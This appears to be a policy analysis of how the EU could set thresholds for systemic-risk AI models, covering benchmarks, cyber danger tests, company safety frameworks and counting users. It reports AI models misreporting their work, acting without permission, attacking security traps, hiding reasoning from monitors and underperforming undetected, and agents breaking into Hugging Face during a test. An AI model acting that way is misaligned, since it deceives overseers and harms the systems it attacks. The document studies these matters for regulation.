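Hobbhahn and colleagues also rely on reputation to deter companies from understating a model's ability, since a low score makes the product look bad. This deterrent is probably strong for a leading model, because hiding a large part of its ability would cost far more in sales than the legal duties would cost. It is weak for a model near the line. Qwen2.5-72B would have dropped below GPT-4o if it had lost just over one percentage point on each of the four benchmarks, and few customers would notice that. Reputation also works only if customers care about the tests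 used in the law. The main commercial index has dropped all of the proposal's benchmarks that it once used, so a poor result on one of them now does a company little harm. Reputation is no deterrent for a model that a company uses only internally, because the model has no customers.

Whistleblowers could report that a company lowered a score on purpose, which no statistical test can establish. Training a model to fail takes engineers, instructions and computing time, so several people would probably know about it. Choosing a convenient setting or the lowest of several runs involves fewer people and is easier to defend as an ordinary decision. If a model underperforms without anyone having trained it to, the staff may not know either. Nobody at DeepSeek could have blown the whistle on R1's score, because it came from somebody else's test and the error was an honest mistake.

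## Would tests for dangerous abilities sort models better?

A general benchmark measures a model's skill in a field such as science or coding, and a regulator has to infer from the score how dangerous the model might be. A test for dangerous abilities gives the model part of a harmful task. Testers might have it break into a simulated company network, or check whether novices plan a laboratory procedure better with its help than without it.

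Even a good test for dangerous abilities measures only part of the risk, which also depends on what a model tends to do and on the circumstances of its use, such as which tools it has. The EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, distinguishes these three factors. A model's abilities and who has access to it matter most for misuse, because a criminal supplies the bad intentions. The model's own tendencies also matter when the risk is that people lose control of it.

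### What a test result proves

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at these 73% of the time.

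These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack combines many. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

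The three successes prove that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model might still fail to break into a bank's network.

A failed test is much weaker evidence than a passed one. Mythos Preview didn't finish "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that includes industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By June, the model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Testers had worked with both an early version and a stronger April version, which may explain the difference.

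A model can also fail a test by chance. One that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and an attacker may be able to try hundreds of times. The institute also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when the model's results were still improving with more tokens. A developer may also make a model underperform on purpose, or the model may do so itself. A failure is therefore evidence about one version of a model with one setup and one budget. This is awkward for a law that relies on danger tests, because they can exempt a model only if it fails them.

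### What ordinary benchmarks leave out

A regulator wouldn't need separate tests for dangerous abilities if general benchmarks already contained enough dangerous tasks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six benchmarks with the Code of Practice's list of 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies. Leading developers commonly used five of the benchmarks, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam. Together they had 194,955 questions, too many for people to classify, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which items on the list each question tested, and a question could count towards several items.

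| What the questions test | Type | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up (hallucination) | Tendency | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Tendency | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | Tendency | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber ability | Capability | 31 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Capability | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
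| Copying or improving itself | Capability | 0 |
| Doing AI research | Capability | 0 |

The large numbers overstate how well the benchmarks cover these topics. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where the judge counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. One specialised benchmark supplies 96% of the bias questions. The judge also found 9,502 questions on handling images and other media, but most only describe a picture in words.

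A model used as the judge can mislabel questions, so Prandi and colleagues had experts label 597 of them and compared the answers. Gemini found 76% of the capability labels that the experts had assigned, and 78% of the labels it assigned were right. Those rates are decent, but they are almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognises rare categories. If only 31 of the 194,955 questions concern cyberattacks, the sample probably contained none for the experts to check. Still, only enormous errors would change the overall picture. If Gemini had missed nine out of ten cyberattack questions, the true number would be 310, or 0.16% of the total.

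The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests. Their study shows that a handful of popular public benchmarks barely test for the worst dangers, but other tests may cover them, and a high general score may still be informative about them.

### A general test first, then the danger tests

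*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's six studies, proposes two tiers to avoid running expensive danger tests on every model.

In the first tier, testers give every general-purpose model fairly cheap tests of general ability and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, such as chats with simulated users. If a model scores below a minimum and raises no red flags, testing normally ends there. Models above the minimum go on to the second tier, as do models meant for high-risk areas such as medical diagnosis, whatever their general score. In this tier, testers look for specific dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A group of experts from several fields would set the minimum and decide what counts as a red flag.

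Vanschoren calls this a "dual trigger" because the EU could classify a model by a combination of its general capabilities and harmful tendencies. The report doesn't specify whether a model would need both. Requiring both would conflict with the AI Act, under which high-impact capabilities are enough on their own. If either is enough, a model could qualify through the danger tests even if it isn't among the most advanced.

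One of the main reasons for having danger tests is to catch models whose dangerous abilities are greater than their general scores suggest, but the first tier could miss some of them. Its quick tests cover only manipulation and loss of control, so a model with mediocre general scores but unusually strong biology skills might never reach the biology tests. Adding a short set of biology and cyber questions to the first tier would reduce this problem with little extra work.

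The tests were also at very different stages when Vanschoren reviewed them in 2025:

| Risk | State of the tests in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Quite mature | Meta's CyberSecEval, based on industry standards |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Several efforts under way | Work by the think tank RAND on models' biological knowledge |
| Harmful manipulation | Early | OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to talk another into sending money |
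| Loss of control | Early | METR's time horizon |

Cyber tests probably matured first because testers can let a model attack a fake network, while nobody can let a model help release a real pathogen. The examples for the last two risks are fairly indirect. Persuading another AI is different from persuading a person. A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model could complete unsupervised, which matters if it escapes control, but doesn't measure whether it would try to escape.

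Many other safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On one of them, AILuminate, many models failed more than 10% of the time. But a weak model would also fail such a test if it agreed to help with a weapon and gave useless advice. A model's tendency to refuse therefore indicates little about how dangerous it is unless it is also good at the task.

Even the mature tests go out of date. In June 2026 Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for detecting flaws in source code, and the AI Security Institute warned that simulations without defenders would soon stop separating the best models. Vanschoren suggests updating tests for dangerous abilities every six months, like general ones.

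### How companies set their own thresholds

The largest developers already base decisions on tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI sets out its rules for this in its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's framework describes levels of dangerous ability in words. The company tests a model, decides which level it has reached, and must then have the safeguards for that level in place.

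OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach "Critical", the top level for cyberattacks. The model can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

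In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then still in development. It delayed parts of the work to strengthen safeguards, and on September 1 it concluded that the model had reached the threshold. This approach sensibly addresses the weakness of failed tests, because precautions begin when a company can no longer rule out the ability, without waiting for proof.

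The evidence came partly from benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI worried that the model may have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

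A law would struggle to use the same threshold. How many systems are "many"? The break-ins that OpenAI describes involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may well have more evidence, and its conclusion is probably right, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could argue for months about that one word. It would also have a financial reason to argue. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. (The breach happened in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test.)

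Replacing the experts with a fixed score would make the threshold clearer but bring back the problems of benchmarks. For example, GPT-6 Astra has already saturated ExploitBench.

Outsiders also can't easily check the decision. Publishing the test tasks would contaminate later tests and might help attackers, so testers have good reason to keep them secret. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its models from inside the company. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask one of them, Apollo Research, to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for its conclusions. OpenAI can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. A regulator would need better access than these terms provide.

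The definitions also vary, even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under laws such as the AI Act, uses legal compute thresholds. It notes that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them and may define catastrophic risk differently. The company can also change its framework whenever it likes, and was already rewriting it in August. A statute that adopted a company's threshold would let the company decide when the law applies to it.

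### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its cyber ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. Within weeks, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access only to a small group of vetted organisations.

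Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join them into complete attacks. Independent evidence supports their concern. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

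Some people had argued that the two models were about equally good at cyberattacks. Epoch AI says this confusion arose because some of the comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview and several of the benchmarks were almost saturated. A legal threshold based on those benchmarks would have treated the two models alike.

The evidence is less clear on finding flaws than on exploiting them. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more because they searched harder. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A law that refers only to "cyber capabilities" would group finding and exploiting flaws together, although the model's lead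 was quite different in each.

Only the danger tests gave a reason to restrict who could use Mythos Preview. A compute threshold would at most have grouped it with dozens of less worrying models, and a count of its few users would have made it look harmless. General benchmarks would have been more useful, at least as an initial filter, since the model had the highest scores so far on a variety of coding tasks. Those scores also suggest that the coding benchmarks left out of *Bench-2-CoP* may reveal more about cyber danger than the 31 questions the paper found.

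In October 2026, Anthropic moved to three tiers of access to its most advanced cyber abilities for security professionals. A law could similarly use a danger test to decide who may use an ability, instead of whether the company may release the model at all.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because it was concerned about the model's behaviour. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

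OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3 although it had reached Critical, the company's most dangerous category for cyberattacks. OpenAI judged that its safeguards were strong enough and that Astra was better aligned with what people wanted than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the company held back the model after Astra because of how that model behaved.

Only tests of GPT-6.1 Astra's tendencies, not measures of its ability, gave a reason to stop. The model would probably have scored slightly higher than its predecessor on general benchmarks, and a threshold for cyber ability would most likely have put both in the same category. Training compute and parameter count don't measure whether a model tells the truth about its work, and the model had no users outside the company.

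A model's tendencies are even harder to write into a legal threshold than its abilities. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. A model that asks permission at every step would pass a strict test but be almost useless, so someone has to decide how much initiative is acceptable.

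Different testers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same models. OpenAI set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Both results may be right, because a model can behave safely in one situation and dangerously in another. A regulator who relied on only one result would rank the two models in the wrong order for some purposes.

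Models may also hide their tendencies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common limits on how capable models may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the model, which makes sense after GPT-6 Astra. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist,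 Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity would also have given no reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model can get better at predicting text and still mislead its users about what it has done.

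## Does a large number of users make a model riskier, and can they be counted?

A model that sometimes misleads people does more harm if more people use it. Tests of abilities and tendencies examine a model on its own, so they don't show how many people its faults will affect. The EU's AI Act therefore also mentions a model's reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's six studies, proposes a way to count the people who interact with a model directly.

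### Small effects on many people

The argument starts from the fact that people use chatbots to learn about the world. The facts a chatbot's answers include or omit can shift what a user believes over months. A slight change in one person's opinion hardly matters to society, but a model with tens of millions of users nudges all of them in the same direction.

In examples from Röttger and colleagues, a model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, use gender stereotypes when it writes stories, treat American customs as the norm, or give wrong information about climate change. A mediocre model can do all of this. A threshold based on the number of users would therefore cover popular models that a test of general ability would leave out because they are well behind the best ones.

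In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) add that a search engine offers several sources, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer, so chatbot users have less reason to compare sources. They cite a 31% fall in visits to health information websites since June 2024. People may well be asking chatbots about their health instead, though we can't tell from this figure whether the answers they get are worse.

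Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe. They expect its harms to be less severe than those of the most advanced capabilities, but "almost certainly materialising right now", because so many people already use these models. This is hard to check because, although researchers can easily show that a model is biased, it is much harder to show that the bias has changed what a country believes. The study doesn't try to measure this.

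### Rare failures

The case for counting users is stronger when the harm is rare but serious. The arithmetic is simple:

people harmed = users × share of users harmed

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. With a billion users, it would seriously harm about 10,000 people. With 1,000 users, there is about a 1% chance that it would seriously harm anyone.

Developers are also unlikely to notice such a fault before release. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, testers would need to run about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

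In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

OpenAI counted people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT had harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some probably got good advice. But with 1.2 million such people every week, how the model replies matters a lot. In OpenAI's own test of over 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. The test conversations were unusually hard, so applying the 9% failure rate to all 1.2 million people would exaggerate the problem. But even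 a tenth of that rate would mean bad replies to about 11,000 people a week.

The number of people harmed depends on the share of users harmed as well as the number of users. A companion app that harms one in 1,000 of its 10 million users harms 10,000 people, as many as the larger chatbot does with 100 times the users.

The count can also leave out people a model affects. Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure, such as reading an article that a model wrote or receiving an automated decision, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count as exposed to the major models. This makes counting possible, but a recruiter who uses a model to screen 10,000 job applicants adds only one person to the count. They also exclude models used in hospitals, infrastructure and finance, where the setting matters more than the number of users.

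### Harm with few users or none

Some of the most worrying models of 2026 had hardly any users. A threshold of 100,000 users would have missed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld.

A model can also do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that experts saw the incident as illustrating two risks, loss of control and the use of AI for cyberattacks. Neither the break-in nor the unauthorized database access that GovAI reported depended on how many users the models had.

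User numbers matter somewhat more for deliberate misuse. If one person in ten million wants to build a biological weapon, a chatbot with a billion users will have about 100 such users, while one with 50,000 will probably have none. But if the smaller chatbot is open to everyone, any of those 100 people can sign up for it tomorrow. For misuse, a regulator should therefore care more about who can access a model than about how many people already use it.

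### The count comes late

Even where reach is the right measure, nobody can count a model's actual users before its release. Lorente and Gardhouse note that ChatGPT had over 100 million users within months of its launch in November 2022. A popular model can affect many people before the regulator receives its first figures, and the developer then needs more time to assess and reduce the risks.

Established companies can predict their user numbers, though. A company about to put a new model into a product with 500 million users knows roughly how many people will use it. *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk), part of the AI Act's preamble, allows thresholds to take into account "the number of users it may affect", which seems to leave room for a forecast. A law could require companies to add up the current users of every product that will run on the new model. This wouldn't help with a start-up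 whose first product suddenly becomes popular, as ChatGPT did.

### How to count

Users are fairly easy to count if a chatbot requires an account. Röttger and colleagues would count the registered users who send more than N requests to a given model within a period such as a month. They don't set N, but want it to be above one, to exclude people who try the model once, and low enough to include casual users. Companies probably track this already, and can usually tell which users are in the EU.

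For chatbots that people can use without an account, the company would count internet addresses instead. This is less accurate, because one person may appear under several addresses, for example on a phone and a laptop. People in an office may share one address, which makes the count too low. People who use a VPN, a service that hides their location, may be counted in the wrong country.

Users are hardest to count when they reach a model through an API, a connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Röttger and colleagues would count customer accounts. Counting requests would be misleading because one customer can make millions. Counting the access keys that identify a customer's software would be no better, since a customer can create many and they aren't tied to a particular model. But one account may represent a huge number of people. If a tutoring company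 with 5 million pupils uses the model, the API's operator sees one customer.

The proposed solution is for both companies to report. The API company reports one user and the tutoring company reports 5 million, so the regulator counts 5,000,001, which is close enough. This works only if the tutoring company is large enough to have to report. If the duty to report started at 5,000 users, and 10,000 small apps with 2,000 users each ran on the same model, the regulator would miss 20 million people. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large providers to serve most users, which would make the gap much smaller, but they acknowledge that nobody has the data yet.

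Adding up reports also counts some people twice. Someone may use the same model in a chatbot at home and in office software at work. Röttger and colleagues think the overall effect is negligible. That seems too confident for a model that companies have built into many popular products. However, a somewhat inflated count does little harm in an initial filter.

### Downloads, surveys and private copies

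Röttger and colleagues reject estimating a model's use from public data such as downloads of open-weight models, developers' bookmarks of their code, or searches for a model's name. These figures would spare the regulator from relying on companies' own reports, but they argue that the figures measure popularity rather than use. A download might end up on a hobbyist's laptop or on a server with a million users. Total downloads also never fall when people stop using a model, most of these figures can't be restricted to the EU, and closed models have no downloads. Some of the figures would be easy to inflate.

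Surveys fail to count a model's users because most people know that they use ChatGPT, but not which model answers them. A regulator would need a count for each model, since the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the model. It would also have to survey a large sample in every EU country, perhaps every month, because models gain and lose users quickly.

Private copies of open-weight models can't be counted. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model only for themselves, because they doubt that such users would add much to a total in the millions. They would include a company that runs a model for its staff, but a regulator would have trouble noticing if that company never reported. The count for an open-weight model is therefore a minimum, while the developer of a closed model can know nearly all of its direct users.

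Companies also make users harder to count by changing the model behind a product name. A regular ChatGPT user may have talked to both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026 without noticing. This hardly matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because each new version would pass any plausible threshold in its first month, but it matters more for a medium-sized product. If a company divides 9 million users equally among three versions of a model, none of them reaches a threshold of 5 million, although all three may share the same bias. A law could prevent this by applying the threshold to the combined users of all versions that a company built from the same base model.

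### Monthly reports and two thresholds

Under the proposal, every organisation that makes general-purpose models available to many people would send the regulator a short monthly table showing how many registered users, unregistered users (counted by internet address) and API users each model has. This would apply to whoever offers the model, even if someone else trained it. For example, a cloud company that hosts Meta's Llama would report its own Llama users, and the regulator would add up the numbers from all the reports for each model.

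The regulator would have to set two thresholds. The first determines who must report. Röttger and colleagues suggest setting it in the thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of organisations, and adjusting it until the reports cover, for example, 90% of all use or the 100 largest providers. The second, probably in the millions of users, determines when a model's reach starts to count towards systemic risk.

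Almost no public data exist on how many people in the EU use each model, so nobody can choose either threshold well yet. Röttger and colleagues would therefore start the reports several months before setting the thresholds. Organisations that had been required to report would continue until they could show that they had dropped below the first threshold, so that they don't keep moving in and out of the requirement. The study doesn't address whether the AI Act gives anyone the power to demand such reports.

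A user count is available later than a figure for training compute and is harder for outsiders to check, since only the companies have the data. But it is fairly hard to game. A company can't reduce its real number of users without losing business, whereas it can train a model to do worse on a test without losing customers. Companies can still dispute who counts as a user, and the EU's experience with online platforms suggests that they will.

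### Laws that already count users

| Rule | Whose users? | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model's registered business users | 10,000 | A presumption that the model has a high impact on the EU market |
| EU Digital Markets Act | A platform service's end users and business users | 45 million a month and 10,000 a year | A presumption that the service is an important gateway to customers |
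| EU Digital Services Act | An online platform's or search engine's users | 45 million a month | Risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers |
| California AI Transparency Act | A generative AI system's visitors or users | More than 1 million a month | A free detection tool and labels for AI-made images, video and audio |
| China's draft rules on human-like chatbots (December 2025) | A chatbot service's users | 1 million registered or 100,000 a month | A security assessment |
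| Decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act | A foreign company's users in South Korea | 1 million a day on average | A legal representative in the country |

Only the AI Act's threshold applies to a model. The others apply to a service or system, whose users are easier to count because the company behind it knows its own customers and can count them regardless of which model it uses.

### The AI Act's 10,000 businesses

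Point (f) of the AI Act's designation criteria in Annex XIII is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Commission must presume that it does if the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

The drafters probably took the 10,000 from the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law that restricts "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* explains that the law presumes a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. The number and much of the wording are the same.

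The threshold of 10,000 business users makes more sense in the Digital Markets Act than in the AI Act. If 10,000 businesses sell through one platform, they depend on it, and its owner can exploit them. A model's business users may be banks with millions of customers or freelancers who use it to write invoices, so 10,000 of them could represent very different amounts of risk. The AI Act also counts registered businesses, while the Digital Markets Act counts active ones, so a firm that opened an account and never used it might count under the AI Act. The EU has roughly 30 million businesses, so a model reaches the threshold once about one in 3,000 has registered, which any moderately successful model could achieve.

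The presumption has less effect than the one for training compute. A company must notify the Commission when its model crosses the compute threshold, but not when the model reaches 10,000 business customers. Instead, the Commission itself has to designate the model, after an overall assessment in which reach is one of several criteria.

It is also unclear whether reach alone can make a model a systemic risk under the Act. Recital 111 treats a model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital can't override an article. Röttger and colleagues consider a reach criterion legally feasible. Still, if the Commission designated a popular but unremarkable model for its reach alone, the company would have a decent argument in court against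 the designation.

Designation might not help much anyway. Röttger and colleagues compared their proposal with the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice and found that the draft's four main risks all came from advanced capabilities. The draft listed discrimination and harm to democratic processes only as further risks to consider. Most of the duties are general enough to include checks for bias, but the developer would also have to protect the model's parameters from theft, which does nothing to reduce a political slant.

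The regulator also has limited staff. Soares reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 people in July 2026, 38 of them in its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strict enforcement, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Adding popular but weaker models would leave the same staff less time for each model, and they would need to understand elections and prejudice as well as cyberattacks.

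### Marketplace loses its businesses

A dispute over the Digital Markets Act suggests how a company might get below the AI Act's user threshold. In September 2023 the Commission designated Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods. It identified Marketplace's business users by looking for "power sellers". But that July Meta had limited how many items each person could list, which might have eliminated those sellers.

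In June 2026 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the designation of Marketplace. According to De Bandt, the Commission hadn't taken proper account of the July changes or explained how businesses could still sell there. The Commission had already ended the designation in April 2025. Its report, published by the Council of the EU, describes how Meta removed business users, after which the Commission found that fewer than 10,000 had been active in 2024.

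Meta got below the threshold by actually removing the users. An AI company might get below a threshold while giving up less. It could stop registering small firms itself and let a cloud company sell them access, so that its own records would list one customer instead of 10,000. The AI Act's phrase "made available to" probably covers the cloud company's customers, but the developer might not know how many there are.

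The same ruling was more favourable to the Commission on Messenger, Meta's chat service. Meta argued that Messenger was just a part of Facebook, but the court let the Commission count every active Messenger user, including those who also used Facebook, without working out how many used Messenger independently. A regulator could use similar reasoning for an AI assistant built into an email program or a social network.

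### Arguments over 45 million

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, sets its threshold at 45 million monthly users because that is about a tenth of the EU's population. Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that lawmakers thought services of this size could create or amplify risks to society as a whole. Zalando, an online fashion shop, argued in court that a qualitative test would identify risky platforms better. The General Court disagreed in September 2025, partly because a marketplace of that size can expose much of the population to dangerous or illegal products.

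The court cases have mostly been about counting. In two of them, the company's figure was below the threshold and the Commission's was far above it:

| Service | Company's count | Commission's count | What they disagreed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | About 30 million | Over 83 million | Shoppers who may have seen only Zalando's own goods |
| Stripchat, a pornography site | 31.8 million | Over 62 million | Visitors who left after one page |

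The law covers Zalando only where other sellers offer goods on its site. Zalando estimated how many people saw those goods from the value of the other sellers' sales. But Zalando's own products and the other sellers' appeared on identical pages, so it couldn't tell who had seen which. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the Commission could therefore treat all 83 million people as having seen the other sellers' goods. If courts applied this reasoning to AI, a company that couldn't show which of its models had served which customers might have to count all of its customers for each model.

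The Stripchat dispute was over a 49% deduction that its operator, Technius, made for visitors who left after viewing one page. The deduction reduces 62 million to about 32 million. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports the Commission's objection that the figure for unique visitors already excluded these people, so Technius was removing them twice. The Commission designated Stripchat in December 2023.

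Similarweb, the analytics firm that had supplied the data, later revised its method and put the number of users at 37.3 million, below the threshold. ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026) reports that the General Court still upheld the designation on October 14, 2026, because it judged the decision on the information available at the time. The court also rejected Google Trends as a way to check the number, since it covers only Google searches and misses people who type in a site's address. Stripchat had spent 17 months in the strictest category before the Commission removed it in May 2025.

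The court defines a user very broadly. People count if they have seen the content, even if they have no account, buy nothing and refuse cookies. A visit may need to last only 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. Companies should exclude automated visits where possible and avoid counting anyone twice. Garot notes that the court was relaxed about overcounting, since the law depends only on whether a service is above the threshold, while undercounting would defeat the law's purpose.

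These rules would need changes for AI models. Röttger and colleagues would count only people who make more than one request, whereas a visit of a few seconds can be enough to count as a user of a platform. Excluding automated visitors also makes less sense when much of a model's work comes from other software. A count of people would treat someone running a thousand agents at once the same as someone who asked for a recipe.

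The EU still has no official method for counting users. The law lets the Commission set one, but *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had given the task lower priority. Zalando complained to Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method led to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law".

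The court's rulings differ on whether counting users requires an official method. The Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly fee that depends on their user numbers, and for this it did use a common method. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission should have put the method into a formal legal act (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). Garot reads those rulings as requiring one method for every purpose under the law. Yet in the Stripchat case the court held that the law was certain enough without an official method, and that companies could choose one that suited them. The Commission has appealed against the fee rulings, and Zalando has appealed against the ruling in its own case. An AI law that set a threshold for user numbers would do well to define "user" before anyone had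 to count them.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot in the Digital Services Act's strictest category, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The law has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it can search the web.

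The official count included only people who used ChatGPT's search function, 159.1 million a month in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that this is only part of ChatGPT's user base. Lorente and Gardhouse had argued for counting everyone, because ChatGPT decides by itself when to search, and does so for about 46% of prompts, so users don't really choose whether they are using a search engine. They also argued that a model answering from memory does much the same job as one that looks things up.

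ChatGPT was far above the threshold whether all its users were counted or only those who got answers from the web. The choice could decide the outcome for a smaller chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU, 40 million of whom get an answer from the web. Counting everyone makes more sense if the concern is what people come to believe, because a wrong answer produced without a web search can mislead them just as much.

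The designation also took a long time. ChatGPT search averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 30, 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold. The Commission designated it 11 months later, and the strictest duties start only in January 2027. Counting users can't explain most of this delay, since the figures were public long before the decision. Monthly reports would help only if the regulator could act on them quickly.

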